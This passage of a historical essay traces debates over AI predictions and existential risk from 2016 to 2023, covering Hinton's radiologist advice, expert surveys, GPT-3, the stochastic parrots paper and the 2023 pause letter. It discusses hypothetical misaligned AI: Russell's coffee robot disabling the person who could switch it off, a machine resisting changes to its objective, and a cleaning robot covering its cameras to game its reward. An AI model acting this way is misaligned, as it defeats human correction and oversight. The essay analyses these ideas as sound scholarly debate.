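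That argument does not depend on what AI can do, and nothing since has refuted it. Jordan also predicted that computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations for "the foreseeable future", and The Institute (2021), a magazine for engineers, was still quoting him three years later. The prediction has no date, so nobody can strictly prove it wrong. But if the foreseeable future means about ten years, it has aged poorly, since professionals now use language models to reason through unfamiliar problems in software, law and medicine.

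### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Some of the exaggeration came from the field's most respected members. At a 2016 machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten, according to a doctor writing in The New Republic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Bengio and Sutton were on stage with Hinton and did not object.

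Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists but still too few, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, and their caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

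Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise and was partly right. AI systems now find abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes draft a first interpretation, as Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. But as of 2025, most tools looked for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. The advice also required knowledge of hospitals. Reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

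Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis and was wrong about the speed but not the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That is a fair account of the prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice, which was about whole careers. The doctor in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. In 2016 Hinton was very confident in AI's abilities but expressed little alarm in public about its dangers, which shows that the two don't always go together.

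### Walsh's survey of experts and readers

In early 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, tested whether outsiders expected more from AI than the people building it did. He asked Müller and Bostrom's question of authors from two AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) gives the median year by which each group saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom had defined it.

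| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts also thought fewer jobs were at risk over the next two decades than the readers did, with estimates of 29 to 31 of the 70 listed occupations, compared with the readers' 36.5. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen expectations to avoid another AI winter. The 2016 ESPAI had found similar dates for a harder target.

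The gap of more than twenty years in the middle column is large, but the readers don't represent the public well. They were mostly graduates, and they reached the survey through an article about an AI program beating top poker players. The medians of 2109 and 2118 are also less exact than they look, because the survey offered no date after 2100. The reassuring conclusion depends on which column one reads. Someone worried about a catastrophe would look at the first column, where the typical expert saw a one in ten chance by the mid-2030s.

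Walsh's survey strengthened Etzioni's complaint about whom Bostrom had asked. Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole had given almost the same date for an even chance of human-level AI as Walsh's non-experts, although the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a later date.

### Safety research and present harms

While the critics were attacking hype, work on AI safety became respectable. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper dealt with accidents rather than superintelligence, and its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal gave it no reason to avoid doing so, or cover its own cameras because its designers had rewarded it for seeing no mess. These examples applied Bostrom's argument about badly specified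 goals to a household machine. Researchers could study such problems with existing systems, whatever they thought about when superintelligence would arrive.

In January 2017, participants at an FLI conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI. One is that the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. These two principles went well beyond the 2015 letter, which had not mentioned such risks, but LeCun still signed, as did Bengio and Hassabis. Someone who thought the expected impact was tiny could accept the wording, but by 2017 mainstream researchers were at least willing to sign a statement that mentioned existential risk.

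Like the signatures on the 2015 letter, these signatures support only a consensus that safety research is worthwhile, but some advocates read more into them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) treats open letters signed by thousands as evidence of a broad consensus on addressing present and future risks, and compares people who reject all concern to those who deny climate change. He grants that "skepticism" is the fairer word for superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker.

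Other researchers thought the field was worrying about the wrong dangers. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times in June 2016 that talk of superintelligence distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Bengio joined other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. Some of these critics were as dismissive of superintelligence as Ng, but they still warned of harm from AI.

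### The 2019 argument about goals and self-preservation

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Etzioni had made a similar objection in 2014. This time Russell and Bengio answered on LeCun's Facebook page, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the exchange.

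Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So the robot presses the button however small *p* is, without any hatred or survival instinct. The general argument, which Muehlhauser had summarised in 2014, is usually called instrumental convergence.

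Zador replied that killing people is risky because others will retaliate. In the same terms, if retaliation would stop the robot from getting the coffee with probability *r*, pressing the button helps only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. Russell's result is certain for the task he defined, but it doesn't establish how many real tasks are like it. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. This didn't help his case, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things Russell wanted to avoid.

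LeCun replied that once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has any reason to protect itself. That is true of fetching coffee, but not of an open-ended goal such as making money on the stock market, an example another participant had already raised. LeCun also thought that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power. Bengio interpreted Russell as worrying that these defensive machines would themselves be armed and might have badly specified goals.

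LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. A large enough penalty for harming people would stop Russell's robot from pressing the button, but Richard Mallah of FLI objected that there are too many possible harms to list and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer maximised clicks, Russell replied that this proved his point, because competent people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users.

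LeCun took the same story as evidence that people notice mistakes and correct them. He suggested that they both accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change it. They disagreed about the risk of building something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. This seems to me the central disagreement, and LeCun's case is weakest here. He relied on people being able to change a machine's objective directly, but a machine pursuing its current objective has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent being switched off.

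LeCun had a stronger argument about the systems of the day. He wrote that almost none were autonomous, and that until somebody had a plausible design for an autonomous system, the debate was about "the sex of angels". Russell replied that people could see the problem with giving a future system a fixed objective without knowing how the system would work. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously. LeCun's observation that few systems were autonomous is now out of date, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

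Bengio, who mostly acted as moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The disagreement was wider than that, because LeCun also thought that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Bengio's own position, the baseline for measuring how far he had moved by 2023, was in between. He thought such machines were not imminent and found the Terminator stories in the media misleading. But he could not rule out AI that would foil people's attempts to give it safe objectives, and he worried about greedy people misusing AI even without superintelligence.

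Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in the New York Times that October, in response to Russell's new book *Human Compatible*. Russell had imagined a machine that solves climate change by getting rid of people. Mitchell doubted that a machine intelligent enough to do this could misunderstand the request so badly, because human intelligence is closely tied to common sense, emotions and values. She was probably right that a highly capable machine would understand what people meant, as language models usually do. But Russell's coffee robot example doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, because the robot could understand people's objections and still have no reason to act on them.

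### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It called this an experiment in responsible publication. OpenAI's stated concern was misuse rather than loss of control, but many headlines said it had built an AI too dangerous to release.

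Several researchers were scornful of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from studying the model. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", and argued that the work was a sound but unsurprising step in a familiar direction. LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Some critics thought the warning was publicity, a charge that critics would later make on a larger scale. Others welcomed the attempt to think about misuse before publication, even if GPT-2 was a weak case for it.

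OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The critics were right that GPT-2 did little harm and that withholding it could not have worked for long. But OpenAI had also said it was preparing for more capable models, and the lack of serious harm from GPT-2 was not evidence about how much harm those models might do.

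## 2020 to 2022: language models and the argument over overclaiming and underclaiming

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Like GPT-2, it had been trained only to predict the next word in a text. Researchers usually adapted such models to a task, such as sorting film reviews, by fine-tuning them, which meant training them further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put 10 to 100 examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new case for GPT-3 to complete. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on a set of trivia questions this way, beating the best fine-tuned models that had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-2 had scored only 4% on a different set of factual questions. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and use a newly invented word in a sentence, but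 it did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. This trend mattered more than any single score because, if it continued, more computing power might produce abilities that Brooks, LeCun and Marcus thought would need new ideas.

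Researchers were slow to react to GPT-3. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, noted "remarkably little interest" from them in May. The public argument began in July, when OpenAI let selected people try the model. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3* that it contained "no major new technology" but was still one of the most important AI systems ever produced. MIT Technology Review combined praise and criticism in the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

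Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis took the second view. OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests for access, so a colleague ran their tests. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another test, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) called the model "a fluent spouter of bullshit" that learned correlations between words "and nothing more".

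Marcus and Davis also reported that GPT-3 called the juice safe when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question. GPT-3's admirers took such successes to mean that the model had the knowledge but the first prompt had failed to draw it out. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. That unpredictability is a good reason not to trust a system, but it doesn't show that the system lacks an ability, since one wording that reliably works is enough to show that the ability is there.

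LeCun was nearly as dismissive. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes him comparing scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. He cited tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former colleagues had co-founded. In those tests, GPT-3 could book appointments, but it overlooked a patient's deadline and gave reckless mental health advice. OpenAI had warned against using GPT-3 for medical purposes.

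Later models soon stopped making these particular mistakes. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reported that by March of that year, a question that had earlier produced nonsense about Donald Trump's tweets and the price of corn was getting the same sensible answer every time. The title raises the suspicion that OpenAI was manipulating the results.

LeCun's analogy is harder to judge. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learned to reason by imitating successful reasoning and then refining it, which is more than predicting ordinary text. Developers added this training to large language models rather than replacing them, so his 2020 phrase "a completely different approach" was too strong, although LeCun could call the training a new approach.

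### The "stochastic parrots" paper

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote the best-known critique of the period with their co-authors. Its claims concerned both what language models are and how building and using them affects people.

The claim about meaning came from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people at either end. When one islander asks for help with an attacking bear, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it knows which words follow which but has never seen the things they refer to. They argued that language models are in the same position because they learn from text alone. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, therefore described such a model as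 stitching together word sequences by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They thought that researchers who pursued higher test scores this way might be misled.

Bender and colleagues also criticized the size of training datasets, because a bigger collection of web text is not necessarily more diverse. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from the forum Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Google had filtered another collection by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

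"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected to the energy used in training. Its most striking figure, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, was an outside estimate for an unusual procedure that trains many designs to find the best one. Google researchers later calculated that this was far too high for the search their company had run. Training BERT, a common model of the time, took about as much energy as a flight across America.

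"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned mostly of harms that arise when people overrate software that writes fluently and trust what it produces. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In another, extremists could use a language model to fill a message board with invented supporters. These harms depend on a model writing well, so the paper does not simply belong with the claims that AI was too weak to matter.

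How well the claim about meaning has held up depends on the definition of meaning. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, accepted that if meaning is the link between words and the world outside language, a system that encounters only words can't learn it. But he pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) that, by this definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it has built a rich internal model of the world from text and uses that model for every sentence. The definition therefore can't be used to predict what the program can do. Bender and colleagues went beyond this definition when they wrote that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", which is a claim that experiments can test.

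Later experiments have mostly contradicted them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models written descriptions of fictional languages with rare or unheard-of combinations of features, so that copying familiar patterns would produce wrong answers. The models consistently moved towards the answers the descriptions implied, and sometimes matched a complicated translation key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that this refutes the strong version of the parrot claim, although they found that superficial plausibility still strongly constrained what the models wrote.

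In slides from 2026, Bender still presents language models as systems whose only input is form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write, and a 2022 survey found language researchers split almost evenly on a similar question. Part of the disagreement is now about what "understand" means. The forecast that accompanied Bender's view, that larger language models might bring the field no closer to machines that handle language competently, has proved wrong.

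Better performance doesn't answer the other objections. A more capable model can still reproduce the prejudices in its training text, and outsiders still can't check that text if nobody has documented it. The paper also said that running a popular model might use far more energy than training it, which mattered more once millions of people were using chatbots.

### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper was already famous when it appeared in March 2021. Google had told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying, and on 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out. Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. According to Fortune (2020), her managers also objected to an email she had sent to colleagues, which they called "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

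Jeff Dean, head of Google AI, wrote to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He said Google had only a day to review it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of that work. Dean had a point about the energy figures. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". This suggests that Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard.

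Later that month, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review of "sensitive topics" that year, which sent some research to its legal, policy and public relations teams. A senior manager had told researchers working on a paper about recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The researchers had written in a draft that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

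Researchers now criticised their employer by name. Four Google scientists told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with studies of harm. One of them was Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru and is listed on the parrots paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company. According to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition stating that "research integrity can no longer be taken for granted" there. The conference that published the parrots paper suspended Google as a sponsor.

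Others doubted that researchers at technology companies could speak freely. Bender, who had tenure, asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google co-authors because she feared what might happen to them. Cynthia Yeung, who had worked at Google for five years, told Axios in *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020) that companies should say plainly that researchers get Silicon Valley salaries in exchange for accepting arbitrary censorship.

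This is some of the best evidence from the period that an employer altered what researchers told the public. In the cases Reuters documented, Google pushed researchers to be more reassuring. Those cases involved the present effects of Google's own products, so we can't infer from them whether anyone at Google was holding back fears about superintelligence.

### Bowman's case against underclaiming

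Bowman published his paper in October 2021, when many language researchers saw hype as the main danger in public communication. He agreed that hype was harmful, and cited an exaggerated claim that machine translation had reached human level. But he argued that researchers had overcorrected and were now "underclaiming", or describing systems as weaker than the evidence showed.

Bowman's main example was Jia and Liang's reading test with distracting sentences, which Marcus had also cited. Bowman compared the best program in the original study with one from two years later, on the ordinary test and on both versions with distractions.

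| Program | Ordinary test | Distracting sentence, harder version | Distracting sentence, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores are out of 100, so the later program made about half as many errors on the distracting passages. Yet in an award-winning 2020 paper, Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The original finding was sound, but Linzen applied it to models that Jia and Liang had never tested.

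Bowman thought this happened easily because researchers usually repeat the tests that earlier models passed on each new model, but not the ones they failed. Anyone who reviews the literature then compares the strengths of the newest systems with the weaknesses of old ones. From the papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference, he picked ten at random. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have studied with much the same code scored 96%.

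Some tests also exaggerate failure by design. If people write questions and keep only those a certain model gets wrong, that model will score zero on them however good it is. Bowman objected that Bender and colleagues had relied on results from a related method when they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place".

Bowman expected underclaiming to do two kinds of damage. A company that can see its language model works may stop listening to researchers who say the model doesn't understand language, even when they correctly warn that it discriminates against job applicants. And officials and the public have little reason to prepare for more powerful systems if they hear that current ones can't do things they already do. Bowman explicitly mentioned catastrophic risks, which was rare in a language research paper, and gave Ng's line about Mars as an example of this complacency.

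His evidence is strong on the first step, from old failures to misleading citations. He didn't measure the later steps, from citations to public belief and from there to late preparation, though they are plausible. He also had no results on Jia and Liang's test from any model newer than 2019. Old failures may persist, as Marcus and Davis said of the flaws GPT-3 shared with GPT-2, so only rerunning the test would show whether newer models still failed it.

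Two audits from 2026 suggest that papers still lag behind the best models. *Frontier Lag* found that the median academic paper in its sample tested models about one generation behind the best available, and that a growing share of papers drew conclusions about a whole class of models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* examined 40 publications and found that the newest model they named was typically about nine months old. That is much less than the nearly three years Bowman found in 2021, but the samples differ, and models now improve faster. Neither audit shows that newer models would have reversed the conclusions. That would be easier to judge if papers followed Bowman's proposal to state which model failed and how it compares with the best ones, but few of the 40 publications identified the exact system they had tested.

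*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* similarly warns that people who think of models as mere parrots might demand less regulation. This part of Bowman's argument is still the hardest to check, because the critics who used the parrot metaphor were themselves asking for more oversight.

### Three public episodes in 2022

On 9 February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He didn't argue for the claim or define consciousness. LeCun answered "Nope" and said that consciousness would need a kind of architecture that no current network had, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?*. Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, replied "agree", as *The Black Box Awakens* (2022) records.

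Many of the other replies were about the remark's effect rather than its truth. Toby Walsh complained that after each such comment it took months to return the conversation to realistic opportunities and threats (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). Futurism reported that the technology critic Jürgen Geuter suggested it was "just a sales pitch". The remark may have helped OpenAI's image, but that isn't evidence that Sutskever didn't mean it. Nobody in the exchange proposed a way to test whether he was right, and later gains in capability haven't provided one.

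Four months later the subject reached a much larger audience when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and later fired him. Lemoine (2022) published a conversation, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, in which the chatbot said that it was a person and that it feared being turned off. He had combined several sessions and edited some of his questions, but not the chatbot's answers.

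Researchers nearly all agreed this time that Lemoine was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*). Marcus called the idea that LaMDA was sentient "nonsense on stilts". The transcript is poor evidence for it. Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a program that has learned from human conversation will tend to produce replies that fit such a premise. In its first line, before he raised the subject, LaMDA had described itself as an "automatic language model".

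That objection applies equally to a more capable chatbot, so later models haven't weakened it. Marcus also said that such systems only match patterns. That claim is harder to maintain after experiments like those of Zimmerman and colleagues, although a capacity for abstraction is not sentience. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned Google about this kind of mistake. Their warning has held up well. According to a later caption to Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has warned about it.

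In November 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles. The company said the model could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. LeCun tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Users quickly found that it also produced false science in a confident academic style. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) called this "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

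Meta took the Galactica demo down after three days. LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Hasnain 2022). Two years earlier he had told the public not to expect much from a rival's language model. He could think, without contradiction, that Galactica was a handy writing aid and no step towards real intelligence, but his launch tweet promised more than the model could reliably do.

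The critics were right about Galactica, and models still invent sources, as in the lawyers' briefs that Brooks described in 2026. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* likewise finds that even very advanced models are not bound to the truth. But people began to get more value from models despite their unreliability. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Galactica disappeared, and it had a million users within days, despite a notice that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

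## 2023: public warnings of extinction and the replies to them

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which did much better than the original ChatGPT on exams and programming problems. Microsoft had already put an early version into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that "a race starts today". Between March and November, some of the best-known AI researchers warned the public that the technology could cause human extinction, while others of similar standing replied that this was very unlikely.

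### The pause letter

The first major warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that reached the press a week later. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for harm.

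In its 2023 letter, FLI called for a slowdown in AI development. This was a big change, since its 2015 letter had not asked anybody to slow down. But the word "extinction" does not appear in the 2023 letter, and two of its four questions to the reader are about propaganda and lost jobs.

Bengio and Russell signed the open letter calling for a pause, and staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had consulted both on the text, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. One of them, Gary Marcus, still thought that people overrated language models but worried about millions of people relying on unreliable systems. Hinton, Ng and LeCun did not sign, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's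 premise.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Some of the early signatures were false, because people shared the letter online before FLI was ready and pranksters added other people's names. FLI then tightened its checks.

The demand for a pause was vague. Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested measuring the computing power used in training, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known when they were about to exceed it. No leading company announced a pause.

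### Why early signatories signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT computer science students, asked signatories whether they wanted a pause and feared for human survival. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early ones from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

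Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some didn't think a pause was a good idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw from the main signatories that the letter might have an impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

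They all believed that companies were releasing powerful systems too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, since none of them could easily do so alone. Others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. A few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, were mainly worried about extinction. Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems. Many more talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a handful of companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, called the whole approach "just bad engineering".

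The study has limits. It was coursework, about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and the sample included business executives and academics from other fields as well as AI researchers. The students also did most of their interviews in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, which may have encouraged some signatories to distance themselves from it. Still, "disagreed with almost every line" is hard to misunderstand, and the interviewees approved how the paper represented them.

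A signature on a long letter mostly shows that the signer would rather see it published than not. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that you weigh up such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". The number of signatures is good evidence that many people in the field thought AI companies were moving recklessly, but poor evidence of how many wanted a moratorium and even worse evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

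### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He wrote on Twitter that he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He denied leaving to criticise the company and said it had acted responsibly.

Hinton's fears included convincing hoaxes, election manipulation and lost jobs, but his fear that machines would escape human control was the one that made news. He had come to suspect that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "but I think they soon may be" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*). According to MIT Sloan, he told a conference two days after the New York Times article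 that he was "sounding the alarm" about an "existential threat" he now saw as fairly imminent.

He had no remedy. At the same conference he said that it might be sensible to stop developing the technology, but naive to think anybody would. He had also told the New York Times that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned, so his absence from the pause letter in March is weak evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was.

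The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not propose a law, a pause or a date.

Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver. Eric Horvitz, whom the press had presented as a reassuring voice in 2015, also signed. LeCun did not, and Marcus's name was missing at release, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had signed.

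| Researcher | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Barto | Signed | Signed |
| Gary Marcus | Signed | Not at release |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | No | No |
| Andrew Ng | No | No |

LeCun had signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, but even people who thought the risk was tiny could agree with their wording. Such people could not consistently agree with the 2023 statement, because it calls for making the risk a global priority, which implies that reducing it is worth a lot of effort. A signature on the statement is also better evidence of concern about extinction than one on the pause letter, because the statement makes no other claim. Some people may still have signed it mainly to draw attention to AI in general. Barto, the co-author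 of Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning, had talked to Struckman about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that pursue badly chosen objectives, and any of these concerns could have led him to sign the statement a month later.

The Center for AI Safety's press release went further than the statement it publicized. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had said only that both risks deserve priority. A person could agree with that and still think one is far more likely than the other.

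### Hearings, a debate and a summit

On 16 May, Sam Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare and suggested he might mean jobs, so Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that "we – the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world, in an answer quoted in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. His answer was much vaguer than the statement he signed two weeks later.

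Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei concentrated on misuse, which does not require AI to escape human control, and warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

On 22 June, Bengio and Max Tegmark of FLI debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. About two-thirds of the audience thought AI posed such a threat before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

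The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2015 Musk and Hawking had been ridiculed for saying similar things.

### LeCun, Ng and the case that the danger was remote

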